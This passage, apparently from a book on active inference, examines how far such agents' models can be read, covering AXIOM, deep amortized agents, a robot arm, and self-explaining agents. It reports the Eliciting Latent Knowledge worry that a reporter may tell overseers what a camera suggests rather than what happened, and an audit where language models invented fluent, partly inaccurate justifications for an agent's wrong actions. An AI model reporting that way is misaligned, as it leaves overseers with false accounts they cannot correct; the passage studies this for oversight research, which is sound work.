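In *AXIOM*, Heins, Van de Maele, Tschantz and colleagues (2025) provide the fullest test so far of learned structure in an active inference agent. Their agent learns to play simple video games from screen pixels without neural networks, and they call it interpretable. It combines four mixture models, each of which explains data as coming from one of several clusters.

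1. The slot mixture model assigns each of the 33,600 pixels on the screen to one of at most 32 slots. A slot stands for an object and has a position, a colour and an extent (its width and height).
2. The identity mixture model sorts the objects by colour and extent into at most 32 types, so that what the agent learns about one bomb applies to all bombs.
3. The transition mixture model holds at most 500 simple motions, shared by all objects. Each one is a linear formula that turns an object's present state into its next.
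4. The recurrent mixture model decides which motion applies. Each of its clusters, at most 5,000, describes a kind of event: where an object is, how fast it moves, how far away its nearest neighbour is, the types of both, the action taken, the motion that follows and the reward.

The agent adds clusters to all four models with the threshold rule described above. It tries to merge clusters only in the recurrent model, every 500 frames, so an object type that it split by accident stays split. To plan, it simulates up to 512 action sequences of 32 steps each and takes the first action of the best one.

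Position, colour and extent have the meanings their names suggest because the designers fixed the formulas that connect them to the pixels, and the agent can't change those meanings. The designers did not fix the meanings of the object types and motions, or of the kinds of event in the recurrent model, in this way.

| Quantity | What gives it its meaning | What a reader has to do |
|---|---|---|
| Position, colour, extent, velocity | The designers' formulas | Read the number |
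| Whether an object is present or moving, and which object is nearest | Rules that the designers wrote | Read the number and know the rule |
| Action and reward | The game | Read the number |
| Object type | The learning algorithm | Look at its typical colour and extent, then choose a name |
| Motion | The learning algorithm | Plot the movement, then choose a name |
| Kind of event | The learning algorithm | Plot where it happens and what reward it predicts |

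Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues suggest "ball in free flight" and "paddle moving left" as examples of motions. The second name is too narrow, because any object that moves left at that speed can use the same motion. However, a name that fits a motion should continue to fit, because the agent never changes a motion's formula after creating it, whereas the averages behind an object type keep shifting with new examples.

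The clusters in the recurrent model come closest to readable rules, such as "when an object of type 2 is near the bottom and falling, expect a reward of −1". Each cluster has seven continuous and six categorical fields, nearly all with fixed meanings. But the model predicts the next motion by averaging over clusters, weighted by how well each one fits, so the best-fitting cluster alone may give a different prediction.

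The agent's goal is easy to find because it pursues the game's reward, so there is no separate C array to interpret. The published formulas are less clear about how the agent weighs reward against information. The printed equation would penalise information gain. The appendix adds information gain to reward, as expected, but then keeps the sequences with the lowest total, which, taken literally, would be the worst ones. These are presumably mistakes, and an auditor can check the public code.

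### Ten games and two baselines

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues built ten games for the test, with single-colour shapes and rewards of +1 and −1. Bounce resembles Pong, Impact resembles Breakout, and in Explode the player catches bombs in a bucket. In Cross, the player has to cross a road without being hit by cars. Each agent had 10,000 steps per game. The baselines were BBF, a neural agent that learns without a model of the game, and DreamerV3, which learns a model inside neural networks. The table shows the mean and standard deviation of total reward over ten runs.

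| Game | AXIOM | BBF | DreamerV3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aviate | −90 ± 19 | −90 ± 5 | −114 ± 20 |
| Bounce | 27 ± 13 | −1 ± 15 | 14 ± 16 |
| Cross | −68 ± 36 | −48 ± 7 | −27 ± 8 |
| Drive | −49 ± 4 | −37 ± 6 | −45 ± 6 |
| Explode | 180 ± 30 | 101 ± 13 | 35 ± 59 |
| Fruits | 182 ± 21 | 86 ± 15 | 60 ± 7 |
| Gold | 190 ± 18 | −26 ± 12 | −21 ± 10 |
| Hunt | 206 ± 20 | 4 ± 12 | 6 ± 9 |
| Impact | 189 ± 45 | 122 ± 20 | 168 ± 83 |
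| Jump | −55 ± 9 | −96 ± 17 | −55 ± 17 |

AXIOM has the best average on six games and ties for best on Aviate and Jump. The paper's text reports that it matched or beat the baselines on every game, but on Cross and Drive it has a lower average than both baselines. On four games it lost more points than it won.

It used between 0.3 and 1.6 million parameters, compared with 6.47 million for BBF and 420 million for DreamerV3. Even 0.3 million is a lot for a person to read, and would take three and a half days at one per second without a break.

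### The evidence that people can read it

The AXIOM paper supports its claim of interpretability mostly with pictures. One shows the path the agent imagines for the ball in Impact. Another shows the recurrent model's clusters where they apply, coloured by the reward they predict, with a red cluster along the bottom of the screen where the player would miss the ball. Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues also plot how merging reduces the number of clusters, and conclude that this reveals "the minimal set of dynamics necessary for optimal performance" and makes the agent's decisions transparent. That conclusion goes too far, because the program tests a limited sample of merges one after another, which doesn't guarantee a minimal set, and the agent scored better on Cross without merging.

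Reading the clusters was most useful on Cross, where AXIOM failed. Merging puts all the safe steps up the road into one cluster, which the agent soon knows well. Collisions with cars of different colours stay in separate clusters, so the agent expects to learn more from them and seeks them out. Two further runs fit this explanation. Without merging, the average score rose from −68 to −34, because each place on the road kept its own cluster and the agent sought them all out. Without the information term, it rose to −7, the best result of any version, but only because the agent stopped trying to cross after its first few collisions.

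The closest thing to an experiment on what the learned types mean is a test that changed the colours halfway through training. In Explode, the agent had learned one type each for the player, the bomber and the bomb. After the change, it created new types for the player and the bomb but assigned the bomber to the old player type, so a "player" label on that type would now be wrong.

Heins, Van de Maele and colleagues then made the agent ignore colour when it identifies objects. All three objects in Explode went back to their old types. The change had no effect in Hunt and Fruits, because rewards and obstacles have the same shape in those games. This is good evidence that engineers can find a variable whose meaning the designers fixed, change how the agent uses it and predict the result. It isn't evidence about the learned types, which were the source of the error. The team also didn't ask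 people to predict the agent's behaviour from its clusters.

Later work has not closed that gap. Da Costa, Ansari and colleagues, two of whom list the VERSES research lab as an affiliation, include interpretability among the capabilities that such models already have, but report no test of it. Their proposal keeps most of the structure fixed. The learner chooses only the model's depth in time, levels of abstraction, independent factors and memory of past motion. They describe structure learning as "currently limited in scale", and note that existing methods track uncertainty about states and parameters but not about structure. An agent like this can report that it is 95 per cent sure an object is of type 3, but not how sure it is that type 3 should exist. Zaghw and colleagues rebuilt the program for renormalising models in 2026, but they did not test whether people can read its states either.

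### When no human concept fits

Naming a learned state assumes that a suitable name exists. Suppose a delivery robot learns two kinds of floor, one where its wheels slip and one where they grip. In the building where it trained, 60 per cent of the slippery places were wet and the rest were covered in gravel or polish. If the robot is 95 per cent sure that the floor ahead is slippery, the probability that it is wet is 0.57. In a building with gravel paths and no leaks, the robot might be just as sure that the floor is slippery when it is almost certainly dry. The model contains no probability that the floor is wet, and calculating one requires facts about the building that the robot has never needed.

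Conversely, one human concept can be spread over many learned states. For example, some set of the Pong model's 233 events probably corresponds to "the ball is heading for the left wall". A person could find those events by watching a clip of each of the 233, then add up the probabilities the agent assigns to them.

That method relies on the clip showing what matters. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu analysed the case where it doesn't in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They imagine an AI that guards a diamond in a vault and predicts what the cameras will show. A thief might tamper with a camera so that it still shows the diamond after it is gone. The AI's internal model may represent the theft, but people see only the camera image.

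One remedy would be to train a second system, a reporter, to answer questions from the AI's internal state, using cases where people know the answer, but this training could not distinguish between two very different reporters. One reports what the AI's model represents, and the other answers with what a person would conclude from the picture. They give the same answers in every training case and differ only when the picture is misleading. Christiano, Cotra and Xu develop this problem with an AI that predicts by inference in a Bayesian network. A discrete active inference agent uses the same kind of model, so making the probabilities explicit does not avoid the problem.

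An explicit model can let a reader distinguish states that produce the same picture by checking where each one leads. Suppose that states 5 and 6 both produce the picture of the diamond with probability 0.99. Anyone who names states by their pictures will call both "diamond in place". But in the transition array B, state 5 leads to a successful weekly inspection by hand, while state 6 leads to an empty stand.

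This depends on whether the agent can observe some consequence of the theft. If nobody ever inspects the vault by hand, states 5 and 6 predict the same future, and an agent that merges states whenever a simpler model predicts as well will merge them. The model would then have no state from which someone inspecting it could learn whether the diamond is gone.

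## What is left to inspect when neural networks do the inference?

AXIOM used no neural networks, but many active inference agents that work from camera images depend on them. *Active Inference in Robotics and Artificial Agents* (Lanillos, Meo and colleagues, 2021) reports that the number of policies grows so rapidly that discrete agents have largely been limited to tasks as simple as a T-maze. It says neural networks scale much further, but "at the cost of losing performance and convergence guarantees, as well as interpretability".

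Beren Millidge, one of the survey's eleven authors, built an early agent of this kind, so the admission comes from inside the field. The survey also lists self-explainability among the abilities that active inference should bring to robots, but does not specify whether agents made of neural networks would have it.

The interpretability claim assumes that the agent computes its action from the model people inspect and that people can access the whole of that model. Both assumptions are in doubt when neural networks do the inference.

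### How amortization works

The small agents in earlier sections compute each belief from scratch using A, B and D. In amortized inference, engineers instead train one network to map observations straight to beliefs, so every later inference reuses the computation spent on training. The hidden state in these agents is usually a list of real numbers, called latents. A typical agent has four networks.

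1. The encoder takes the newest observation and the previous hidden state, and returns a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each latent. These numbers are the agent's belief, and the encoder replaces the calculation by Bayes' rule.
2. The decoder takes a hidden state and returns a distribution over observations, such as a predicted camera image. It replaces A.
3. The transition network takes a hidden state and an action, and returns a distribution over the next hidden state. It replaces B.
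4. The policy network takes a hidden state and returns an action or a probability for each action. It replaces the scoring of policies, although some agents do without it and go on scoring.

The first three networks learn together. At each recorded step, the program runs the encoder and draws one hidden state from the resulting belief, as s = μ + σε, where ε is a random number from a standard normal distribution. It then runs the other two networks and computes the loss:

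$$F_t = D_{KL}\left(q(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, o_t)\,\|\,p(s_t \mid s_{t-1}, a_{t-1})\right) - \mathbb{E}_{q}\left[\ln p(o_t \mid s_t)\right]$$

This loss is the variational free energy from the first section. The first term is the distance between the encoder's belief and the transition network's prediction, and the second is large when the decoder predicts the observation badly. The program repeatedly makes small changes to the weights of all three networks to lower the loss. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and colleagues (2022) point out in *The Free Energy Principle for Perception and Action* that machine-learning researchers train variational autoencoders, a common kind of image model, with the same loss.

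The policy network usually learns from expected free energy. Mazzaglia and colleagues write an action's score as its G for the next step plus the expected score of what the policy does afterwards:

$$G_\pi(s_t, a_t) = G(s_t, a_t) + \beta\,\mathbb{E}\left[G_\pi(s_{t+1}, a_{t+1})\right]$$

The discount β, between 0 and 1, gives distant steps less weight. A network can learn to output the discounted total directly, but a reader cannot tell from that one number how much of it is preference, how much is information gain, or which future step matters most.

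Once trained, an agent with a policy network can act by running only that network and the encoder. It does not need to run the decoder or the transition network, which hold its generative model.

### When the encoder and the model disagree

Suppose a robot estimates how steeply the floor tilts, in degrees. Its prior for the tilt is N(0, 1), a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, and its sensor adds noise of variance 1. The sensor reads 2. Bayes' rule gives the exact posterior N(1, 0.5), halfway between the prior mean and the reading. The robot's encoder, however, returns a mean of 1.6 with the same variance. The distance between the two beliefs is

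$$D_{KL} = \frac{(1.6 - 1)^2}{2 \times 0.5} = 0.36 \text{ nats}$$

The surprise of the reading is 2.27 nats. Free energy equals the surprise with the exact belief, but is 2.63 nats with the encoder's belief. The difference is the amortization gap. It is separate from the mean-field error, since the encoder could have returned the exact belief.

If the robot slows down whenever it gives a tilt above 1.5 degrees a probability over 0.5, the gap changes its action. The encoder gives such a tilt a probability of 0.56, so the robot slows down, but the exact posterior gives 0.24. A reader who worked from the prior and the likelihood, as one can with the rain agent, would therefore wrongly predict that the robot would not slow down. A log of the encoder's output would correctly explain the action, but it would not show that the robot's model implies a different probability.

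The average training loss can hide such errors because unusual readings, where an inspector most wants a reliable belief, are too rare to affect it much. Suppose the encoder is exact for readings between −2 and 2 and off by 0.36 nats outside that range. Under the model, only 16 per cent of readings fall outside the range, so the average excess loss is about 0.06 nats.

An engineer can measure the gap for a single observation by starting from the encoder's answer and improving it step by step. In this example the excess free energy is (μ − 1)². Gradient descent with a step size of 0.25 moves the mean from 1.6 to 1.3 and then to 1.15, which reduces the excess from 0.36 to 0.09 and then to about 0.02. Some robot controllers that Lanillos and colleagues describe have no encoder and always infer the state this way, running the decoder and using its error to correct the state.

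Those controllers remove the amortization gap, but their beliefs can still mislead a reader. Many encode the goal as a prior on the state, which by design pulls the belief towards the target. If an arm is at position 0, its target is 1, and the sensor and the prior are weighted equally, the belief will be 0.5. Lanillos and colleagues note that the belief in such a controller is accurate only once the robot has reached its target.

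### The first deep agents

In *Deep Active Inference*, Ueltzhöffer (2018) built one of the earliest agents of this type and tested it on the mountain car problem. A car starts in a valley at position −0.5 and has to reach and hold position 1.0. Its engine's maximum force is 0.03, but the slope at position 0 pushes back with 0.05, so the car has to roll backwards first to gather speed. The agent senses the car's position, its own motor command and a distorted copy of the position, but not the car's speed.

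The agent's hidden state has ten latents. Ueltzhöffer reserved one for the goal by setting it to a tenth of the sensed position, with a standard deviation of 0.01. For the last ten of the 30 time steps, he fixed this latent's prior at a mean of 0.1, which corresponds to position 1.0, with the same standard deviation. A reader can calculate the penalty for being at any other position. At the start position, the latent is −0.05 and the penalty is 0.15² / (2 × 0.01²) = 112.5 nats per step, while at 0.9 it is half a nat. This preference is as clear as an entry in C. Ueltzhöffer nevertheless called the method "very ad-hoc and restricted", since it covers only goals that a designer can link to a latent by hand.

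Each training step sampled 10,000 variations of the weights and moved the weights towards those with lower free energy. After about 250 steps the car learned to swing backward, and by step 30,000 it swung left briefly, climbed to the target and stayed there.

Nobody assigned a meaning to the other nine latents. Ueltzhöffer argues that the agent must represent its speed, because it pushes left at the start and later pushes right at the same position. The argument is sound, but it rests on behaviour, and he does not identify which latents represent the speed. The layer sizes he gives imply that the whole agent has fewer than 2,000 weights. A person could read them all in about half an hour and still not know where the speed is represented.

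Ueltzhöffer examined the agent's expectations by sampling from its transition network and decoder. The samples closely matched the car's real trajectory, including the distorted position signal. He then fixed the motor commands to the usual sequence, shifted by ten time steps, and sampled what the agent expected to sense. Nine of ten runs showed the usual trajectory shifted by the same ten steps. In the first ten steps, though, the car's expected position stayed at the start despite a strong push to the left. Ueltzhöffer suggests that the agent's expectations about its position were too strong, and that it had experienced only a small part of what the car can do.

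His sampling procedure does not give a direct view of the agent either. It fills in the missing senses with random guesses, then encodes and decodes them repeatedly until they settle. One run in ten never settled, so a wrong answer can come from the procedure as well as from the agent. The transition network also takes only the previous hidden state as input, so a reader cannot use it directly to find out what would have happened if the agent had acted differently.

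The larger problem concerns the premise about computation, because the decoder and transition network, which produce the samples, take no part in the driving. When the car drives, the encoder produces a state and the policy network turns it into a motor command. The decoder and transition network shaped the encoder and policy network during training, but deleting them afterwards would leave the driving unchanged. This is uncomfortably close to Lipton's example of one model that plays a game and another that explains the moves, although here the same training shaped both.

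Millidge's 2020 agent learned the recursive score described above. Lanillos and colleagues count it among the agents that matched strong reinforcement-learning systems on tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart and landing a simulated spacecraft. The agent observes the full state in these tasks, so its inputs have names, but that does not make the networks that turn those inputs into a score and an action any more readable.

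The 2020 agent by Fountas, Sajid and colleagues left more of its planning open to inspection. Lanillos and colleagues list it with a set of tests called Animal-AI. According to Mazzaglia and colleagues, it used environment rewards as its preferences and combined a learned prior over actions with a search through possible futures. Such a search can record the futures it scores, so a reader can see which alternatives the agent rejected, except those that the learned prior kept out of the search.

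Mazzaglia and colleagues write in a 2022 survey that nothing can ensure an agent's learned representation matches the external states, because the agent never observes those states. This is the identifiability problem from the previous section in a neural setting.

The survey also describes agents without a decoder. Reproducing an image pixel by pixel wastes capacity on details such as wall texture and can miss small objects that matter, so some designers replace that part of the loss with a test of whether each state fits its own observation. Mazzaglia, Verbelen and Dhoedt built an active inference agent this way in 2021. The survey raises the question of how an agent without a likelihood model can recognise that it has reached its preferred outcome. Inspectors face a similar difficulty because they have no predicted image to look at.

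### A robot that scores 64 actions

*Real-World Robot Control by Deep Active Inference with a Temporally Hierarchical World* (Fujii and Murata, 2025) goes back to scoring actions while the robot runs. The robot arm moves coloured balls between a dish, a pot and a pan, and opens or closes the pot's lid. It learned from people who steered it through eight patterns of movement, such as moving a ball from the dish to the pan.

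Its hidden state has a slow part and a fast part. A separate network compresses ten seconds of arm movement into one of 64 abstract actions. Another network, the abstract world model, predicts the slow state ten seconds ahead for each action. The robot decodes each prediction into an image, computes its expected free energy and carries out the action with the lowest value. Evaluating all 64 actions takes 2.4 milliseconds, compared with 72 milliseconds for stepping through the full world model.

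Fujii and Murata expected the slow state to track the task's progress, such as where the balls and the lid are, and the fast state to track passing detail. They hoped each abstract action would match one of the eight patterns. They report no test of what either state represents, but they found that different abstract actions lead to different predicted images. When the robot carried out one of these actions, it moved the ball from the dish to the pan as predicted.

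The robot reached its goal in 70.7 per cent of 164 trials. A version without the slow and fast levels reached 51.2 per cent, and a diffusion policy, a network that generates arm movements directly, reached 24.4 per cent. A version that scored actions with the full world model reached 37.2 per cent. The robot itself did not score actions this way, so a reader who ran the full model to check its choices would be comparing them with predictions it never used. In a simulated benchmark, the gain over the diffusion policy was small (37.5 against 34.8 per cent), and the robot never succeeded in switching a light bulb on or off.

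Decoded predictions helped to show why the robot failed. Starting from a scene with one blue ball, the model predicted that an abstract action for moving a ball out of the pot would lead to red balls on both the dish and the pan. Nobody had demonstrated this action with an empty pot. Fujii and Murata trace most failures to inconsistent predictions like this one. In some trials, for example, the robot grasped nothing and then "placed" the missing ball in the right spot. A person can easily see such an error in the decoded predictions, but could not have found it by reading the weights.

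The goal is also visible, because it is a photograph. The robot prefers predicted images with a small squared pixel difference from the goal image. But the photograph also includes details that nobody intended as part of the goal. If a ball covers 12 of the image's 5,120 pixels, a misplaced ball changes 24 pixels, 12 where it is and 12 where it should be. An arm that stops slightly to one side might change 40 and count for more. A reader who sees the goal image would say that the goal is to get the ball in the pan, but the formula gives at least as much weight to where the arm comes to rest.

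The scores themselves are useful evidence. In one test, the blue ball lay in the pan and the pot's lid was closed, so the robot could not know whether the pot held a red ball. Fujii and Murata published the scores of two actions under two settings of γ, which in their formula multiplies only the preference part:

$$G = \gamma \times \text{distance from the goal image} - \text{expected information gain}$$

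With two settings and two unknown quantities for each action, a reader can recover both parts, assuming that neither changes with γ.

| | Move the blue ball | Open the lid |
|---|---|---|
| Published score at γ = 100 | 42,100 | 145,000 |
| Published score at γ = 0.0001 | −4.67 | −6.11 |
| Distance from the goal image | 421 | 1,450 |
| Expected information gain (nats) | 4.71 | 6.26 |

Opening the lid offers about 1.5 nats more information but ends about 1,029 further from the goal image, so the objective favors opening it whenever the goal weight γ is below 1.5 / 1,029, or roughly 0.0015. Information has practically no influence at γ = 100, and the goal has practically none at γ = 0.0001. At the lower setting, it is true that the robot opened the lid to find out what was inside, because a person set γ so low. Fujii and Murata acknowledge that the switch depends on a hand-tuned number and that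 they did not test whether the exploring helped to solve a task. This analysis was possible because the objective is explicit, even though nobody knows what the latents mean.

### What stays explicit

| Part | What a reader finds in a deep agent | How to read it |
|---|---|---|
| Objective | A formula, sometimes with added terms or weights | Read the formula and the code |
| Factorisation | Which network feeds which, and any split the designers made | Read the diagram |
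| Preferences | A reserved latent, a goal image or a reward function in some agents, learned numbers in others | Read them, if a person wrote them down |
| Beliefs | A mean and a standard deviation, or a set of probabilities, for each latent | Read the numbers, without knowing their subject |
| Meaning of the latents | Usually nothing | Change the world and see which latents move |
| Likelihood and transitions | Weights | Run the networks and look at the predictions |
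| Policy | Weights, or a list of scored actions | Compare the scores, or vary the input |

A reader who assumed the textbook objective would misjudge what training favoured in Fujii and Murata's model, because they add a term for predicting the image from the slow state alone and change the weighting of the complexity term. The factorisation is also less informative than in a small agent. An arrow from "slow state" to "fast state" shows only where information can flow, whereas the missing arrow between "rain" and "sprinkler" in the garden model meant that neither directly affects the other in the world.

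Ueltzhöffer's car does not use its generative model when choosing commands, but the robot of Fujii and Murata does. In both cases people can print every weight of the model, though they can't understand the model by reading the weights.

### Making the latents readable

The robot's discrete latents resemble the named states of a small agent, but they are only part of its state. The slow state has four variables with four possible values each, or 256 combinations, which a person could go through. The fast state has eight variables with eight values each, or about 16.8 million combinations. The decoder also uses 32 real-valued numbers from the slow state and 128 from the fast state, so a dictionary of the discrete values would leave out whatever those 160 numbers encode.

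The 64 abstract actions are easier to inspect. Each one always decodes to the same ten seconds of arm movement, so an engineer could watch the robot perform all of them in under eleven minutes and name them. The names would describe the movements but not their results, which depend on where the balls are.

Object slots divide the hidden state by object, as in AXIOM. But a neural network with slots usually learns a list of unnamed numbers for each object. The division would still have helped with the imaginary red balls, since a program can count occupied slots and reject any prediction in which the number of balls changes. This works only if the network keeps one object in each slot.

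A more direct fix is to train latents to match concepts that people already have. *Concept Bottleneck Models* (Koh, Nguyen et al., 2020) describes networks that first predict human-labelled concepts and then compute the answer from those concepts alone. For the robot, people could label training images with "lid closed" and "ball in pan" and add a penalty whenever the corresponding latent is wrong.

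The label may then be accurate but incomplete. *Promises and Pitfalls of Black-Box Concept Learning Models* (Mahinpei, Clark and colleagues, 2021) showed that concept values can carry information beyond the concepts themselves, a problem known as leakage. Suppose the latent for "lid closed" is 0.97 when the robot saw a ball go into the pot before the lid closed, and 0.95 when it did not. The label is "closed" in both cases. The training penalty, the negative logarithm of the value, is 0.03 and 0.05 respectively, so training hardly discourages the difference. A policy network can learn to open the lid at 0.95 and leave it shut at 0.97. The inspector sees that the robot is nearly certain the lid is closed both times, and finds no reason for the change in behaviour.

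Rounding the latent to 0 or 1 would close this channel, but it would also erase the robot's real uncertainty about the lid, which an active inference agent needs to calculate information gain. The robot would stop looking for evidence about anything it had rounded to a certainty.

Hybrid designs leave the networks unreadable and put an explicit model above them. Lanillos and colleagues describe one such design, by Pezzato and colleagues, for mobile robots in a shop. An engineer writes a task, such as stocking a shelf, as a behaviour tree, which is a diagram of steps and conditions. The tree supplies preferences to a discrete active inference agent, which chooses actions and can repeat or skip a step when something unexpected happens. Lanillos and colleagues report that this combination provides safety guarantees and makes the robot's high-level behaviour converge to its goal.

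If a network reports to such an agent whether the shelf is empty, the explicit model needs an entry in A for how reliable that report is. Suppose A gives 0.99, but in poor light the network is right only 80 per cent of the time. Starting from even odds, an agent that receives the report "empty" will put the probability that the shelf is empty at 0.99 instead of 0.8, even though its arithmetic is correct. A person can find this mistake without opening the network, however, by checking the shelf a hundred times in poor light and counting how often the report is right.

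## Do explanations drawn from the model tell people the truth?

Most people who depend on an agent will never inspect its arrays. They will read a sentence about it, which can mislead them in two ways. It can misreport what is in the agent, or it can accurately report a belief that is wrong. The rain agent in the garden with the sprinkler, for example, could accurately report its belief that it had rained and still misinform its owner if the sprinkler had run instead.

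### Agents that report on themselves

Albarracin and colleagues propose a three-level architecture in which the agent infers its own beliefs as well as the state of the world, and a language model puts those beliefs into words. They expect such an agent to explain its decisions better and to spot its own biases and errors. They consider it fairly straightforward to teach a generative model to report its beliefs, and they cite two earlier models as precedents.

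Smith, Lane and Parr (2019), in *Neurocomputational mechanisms underlying emotional awareness*, describe a model that reproduces how people with more or less emotional awareness report their feelings. Smith, Parr and Friston (2019), in *Simulating Emotions*, built a related model that must learn emotion concepts before it can infer which emotion it is feeling. What it learns depends on its early experiences, the stability of its surroundings and its habits of attention. Two agents in the same bodily state could therefore name different emotions, with each correctly reporting its own inference. The second model does not include verbal report, which the paper leaves to later work.

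The other precedent is *Understanding, Explanation, and Active Inference* (Parr and Pezzulo, 2021), which simulates an agent in a T-maze much like that of Wilson and colleagues, where a cue shows which arm holds the reward. After two moves, the agent is asked why it made one of them, and it answers by filling the gaps in a fixed sentence.

The model has a fast and a slow level. The fast level tracks the agent's location, the side the reward is on, and the words of the conversation. The slow level retains the information the agent needs to answer questions after the maze, which includes its two moves, the reward's side, and which move the question was about. In the simulation, the agent visited the cue, learned that the reward was on the right, and went there. When asked about its first move, it answered that it had not known where the reward was and had explored by going to the cue. When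 asked about its second, it answered that it had known and had gone to find the reward. Both answers match plots of its beliefs.

However, the agent derived these answers from its moves rather than from its earlier beliefs. The slow level stores the moves, and tables written by the designers link each combination of moves to words. The tables link a first move to the cue with "did not know" and "explored", and they treat a move straight to the reward as evidence that the agent knew where the reward was. An agent that skipped the cue and found the reward by guessing would therefore tend to answer that it had known, although its belief at the time was 0.5. A log would expose the mistake, but it would need to record each belief as it stood at that step, because an agent that passes messages backwards in time revises its belief about the first step once it has seen the reward.

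Answering also changes the agent. In the simulation, it became more confident about which side the reward was on as it spoke, because it treated its own words as evidence. As an invented example, suppose it believes with probability 0.9 that the reward was on the right, and its model gives the word "right" a probability of 0.95 if the reward was there and 0.05 if it wasn't. It says "right" because of its belief, hears the word, and raises its belief to 0.855 / 0.860 = 0.994, although it has learned nothing new about the maze. An inspector who reads such an agent's beliefs after questioning it will therefore find it more confident than it was when it acted.

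### Answers about things that never happened

Parr and Pezzulo also questioned an agent that had never been in the maze. Its first answer made little sense, since it claimed that it had not known where the reward was but had gone straight to it on the left. On a second attempt, having heard its first answer, it settled on a consistent story in which it had guessed wrong. The agent could not reply "I don't know", an option that Parr and Pezzulo suggest adding. They conclude that insight into one's own behaviour is a kind of confabulation, which data constrain to varying degrees. This weakens the case for using self-report to check an agent, since the second answer was more coherent than the first but no more true.

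In a follow-up, *The active construction of past episodes*, Parr, Pezzulo and Friston (2026) replaced the maze with a walk. The agent reaches a junction where one path leads home and the other is flooded. It goes back to a signpost to check which is which, takes the right-hand path home, and then has to explain its first move. To imitate disorders of human memory, they weakened one part of the model at a time. The healthy agent replays the walk in its beliefs during the conversation, and this replay can go wrong separately from the answer.

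| Part weakened | Memory of the walk | Answer about the first move |
|---|---|---|
| None | Accurate | It was unsure of the way, so it went back to the signpost |
| Slow level's predictions of place, direction and plan | Vague, until the agent heard itself say "right" | Correct about the direction home |
| Slow level's predictions of the words | Accurate | It knew the way home was on the right and went right, which explains the second move |
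| Suppression of current vision during the conversation | Wrong, with a return to the junction after the signpost | Largely unaffected |
| Persistence of the slow states | Partly preserved, but the direction home was lost | It didn't know the way home was on the right, so it checked by going right |

In the third row the memory is right and the answer is wrong, and in the fourth nearly the reverse is true. Someone who heard only the answers could not tell which kind of damage the agent had, or in some cases that it had any, but someone with the model could, because plots of the agent's beliefs show where the uncertainty enters. The explicit model is still the better source, and the agent's answer is a lossy summary of part of it.

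### A language model as narrator

Albarracin and colleagues proposed using a language model for the last step. *Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* tests one in that role, but on a simpler agent that does not model itself. The agent tracks German electricity demand and can change generation by up to 5 MW each hour. Its belief is a normal distribution over demand's current level, trend and volatility. On ordinary data, its estimate of demand is off by about 403 MW on average, less than 1 per cent of the grid's capacity.

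After each step, a program wrote a prompt containing the agent's previous belief, the new reading, the updated belief, a forecast for the next hour, the gap between that forecast and the agent's expectation, and the action. A language model then had to explain in one sentence why the agent chose the action. The auditors tried GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini.

The first test added 600 MW to every reading for ten steps. The agent's belief followed, and by the tenth step it was 490 MW away from where clean data would have put it. It recovered within three steps once the false readings stopped. None of the 30 explanations written during those ten steps pointed out a discrepancy, questioned the reading or recommended a check. At the tenth step, true demand was 52,180 MW, the reading was 52,780 MW and the belief was 52,640 MW. GPT-4o described the agent's increase in generation as a routine response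 to a small rise in demand.

That sentence reported the agent's belief faithfully, since the agent did estimate demand at that level. The auditors could measure the error only because the belief was explicit, which let them compare it with the belief from clean data. They note that this comparison would have been much less clean for an agent with an implicit, learned state, although any filter with an explicit posterior would have allowed it. The explicit estimate also misled the narrator, because an accurate account of a belief does not guarantee that the belief is true.

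It is harder to judge how badly the language models did, because the prompt gave them little information. It labelled the false reading "Observed actual demand" and covered one step at a time, so no model could see the ten steps together. The forecast for the next hour was 480 MW below the reading, a gap not much larger than the agent's average error.

The auditors didn't run a simple detector, which would have helped to settle the matter. Suppose an independent estimate of demand had normally distributed errors averaging 403 MW in size, or a standard deviation of about 505 MW. A single reading 600 MW off would be an unremarkable 1.2 standard deviations from the expected value. If the errors were independent from hour to hour, the average of ten such readings would be 3.8 standard errors away, and a few lines of code could detect the discrepancy.

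It isn't clear whether the agent's own model could have detected the false readings. The paper gives the standard deviation of sensor noise as 2 MW, which would make a 600 MW error enormous. But the prompt template multiplies the agent's figures by 1,000, which suggests that the agent works in thousands of megawatts. The noise would then be 2,000 MW, and the agent would have no reason to find the false readings surprising.

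### Reasons for wrong actions

The second test used actions that the auditors judged to be wrong. An action counted as wrong if it went against the next hour's change in demand and the agent's own planner had given a better score to an action in the other direction. The auditors collected 20 such actions for each language model and presented each one as the agent's deliberate choice. GPT-4o and Claude 3 Opus each justified 16 of their 20 fluently, and Gemini justified 19.

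In one of these cases the reading was 49,840 MW, the forecast was 50,210 MW, and the agent cut generation. Claude 3 Opus wrote that the agent anticipated "a softer next-hour load relative to current generation". The prompt didn't include the current level of generation, and the forecast was 370 MW above the reading. Demand rose to 50,920 MW. The auditors say the cited numbers and forecast directions in these explanations are correct, which fits this example poorly.

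Here the explanations failed as accounts of the agent itself. The prompt asked why the agent chose an action but included no expected free energy for any action, no preferences and no alternatives. It also left out the covariance, the part of the belief that records how uncertain the agent is, even though proponents say black boxes lack such a record. Without this information, the language model had to make up a reason. If the planner had scored another action better, an agent that always takes the best-scoring action would have chosen that one, so the true explanation might be a random draw or a fault in the program.

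*Triggers and Diagnostics for LLM-Based Interpretability Failures in Active Inference Agents* acknowledges that its 80 to 95 per cent rate is weak evidence. The prompt presupposed a good reason and told the model to avoid the mathematics, so it arguably invited a justification. The auditors did not try neutrally asking whether the action was consistent with the state. The cases come from about eight days of data, the logs do not record how they were selected, and the auditors formalised their criterion for a wrong action after the experiment. With only 20 cases each, the three models can't be ranked, since the 95 per cent interval for 16 out of 20 runs from 58 to 92 per cent. Even on ordinary data, the explanations scored only 78 per cent for quality with Claude 3 Opus and 66 per cent with GPT-4o. Both models date from 2024, so newer ones may do better or worse.

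The auditors propose several remedies but test none. One is to make the narrator compare the chosen action with the next best. An active inference agent hardly needs a language model for this, since the program has already computed the scores. A template could report that the two-arm agent chose left with a score of 0, against 1.76 for right, when its belief that the reward was on the left was 0.9. A reader could check each of these numbers.

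An explicit model also allows a direct test of any narrator. The two-arm agent has a double that makes the same choices but distrusts cues and prefers to avoid the reward. An engineer can give the narrator both agents and check whether the explanation changes from seeking the reward to avoiding it. If it doesn't, the narrator is describing only the behaviour, and its account of the agent's beliefs and preferences is a guess.

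### What people do with a readable model

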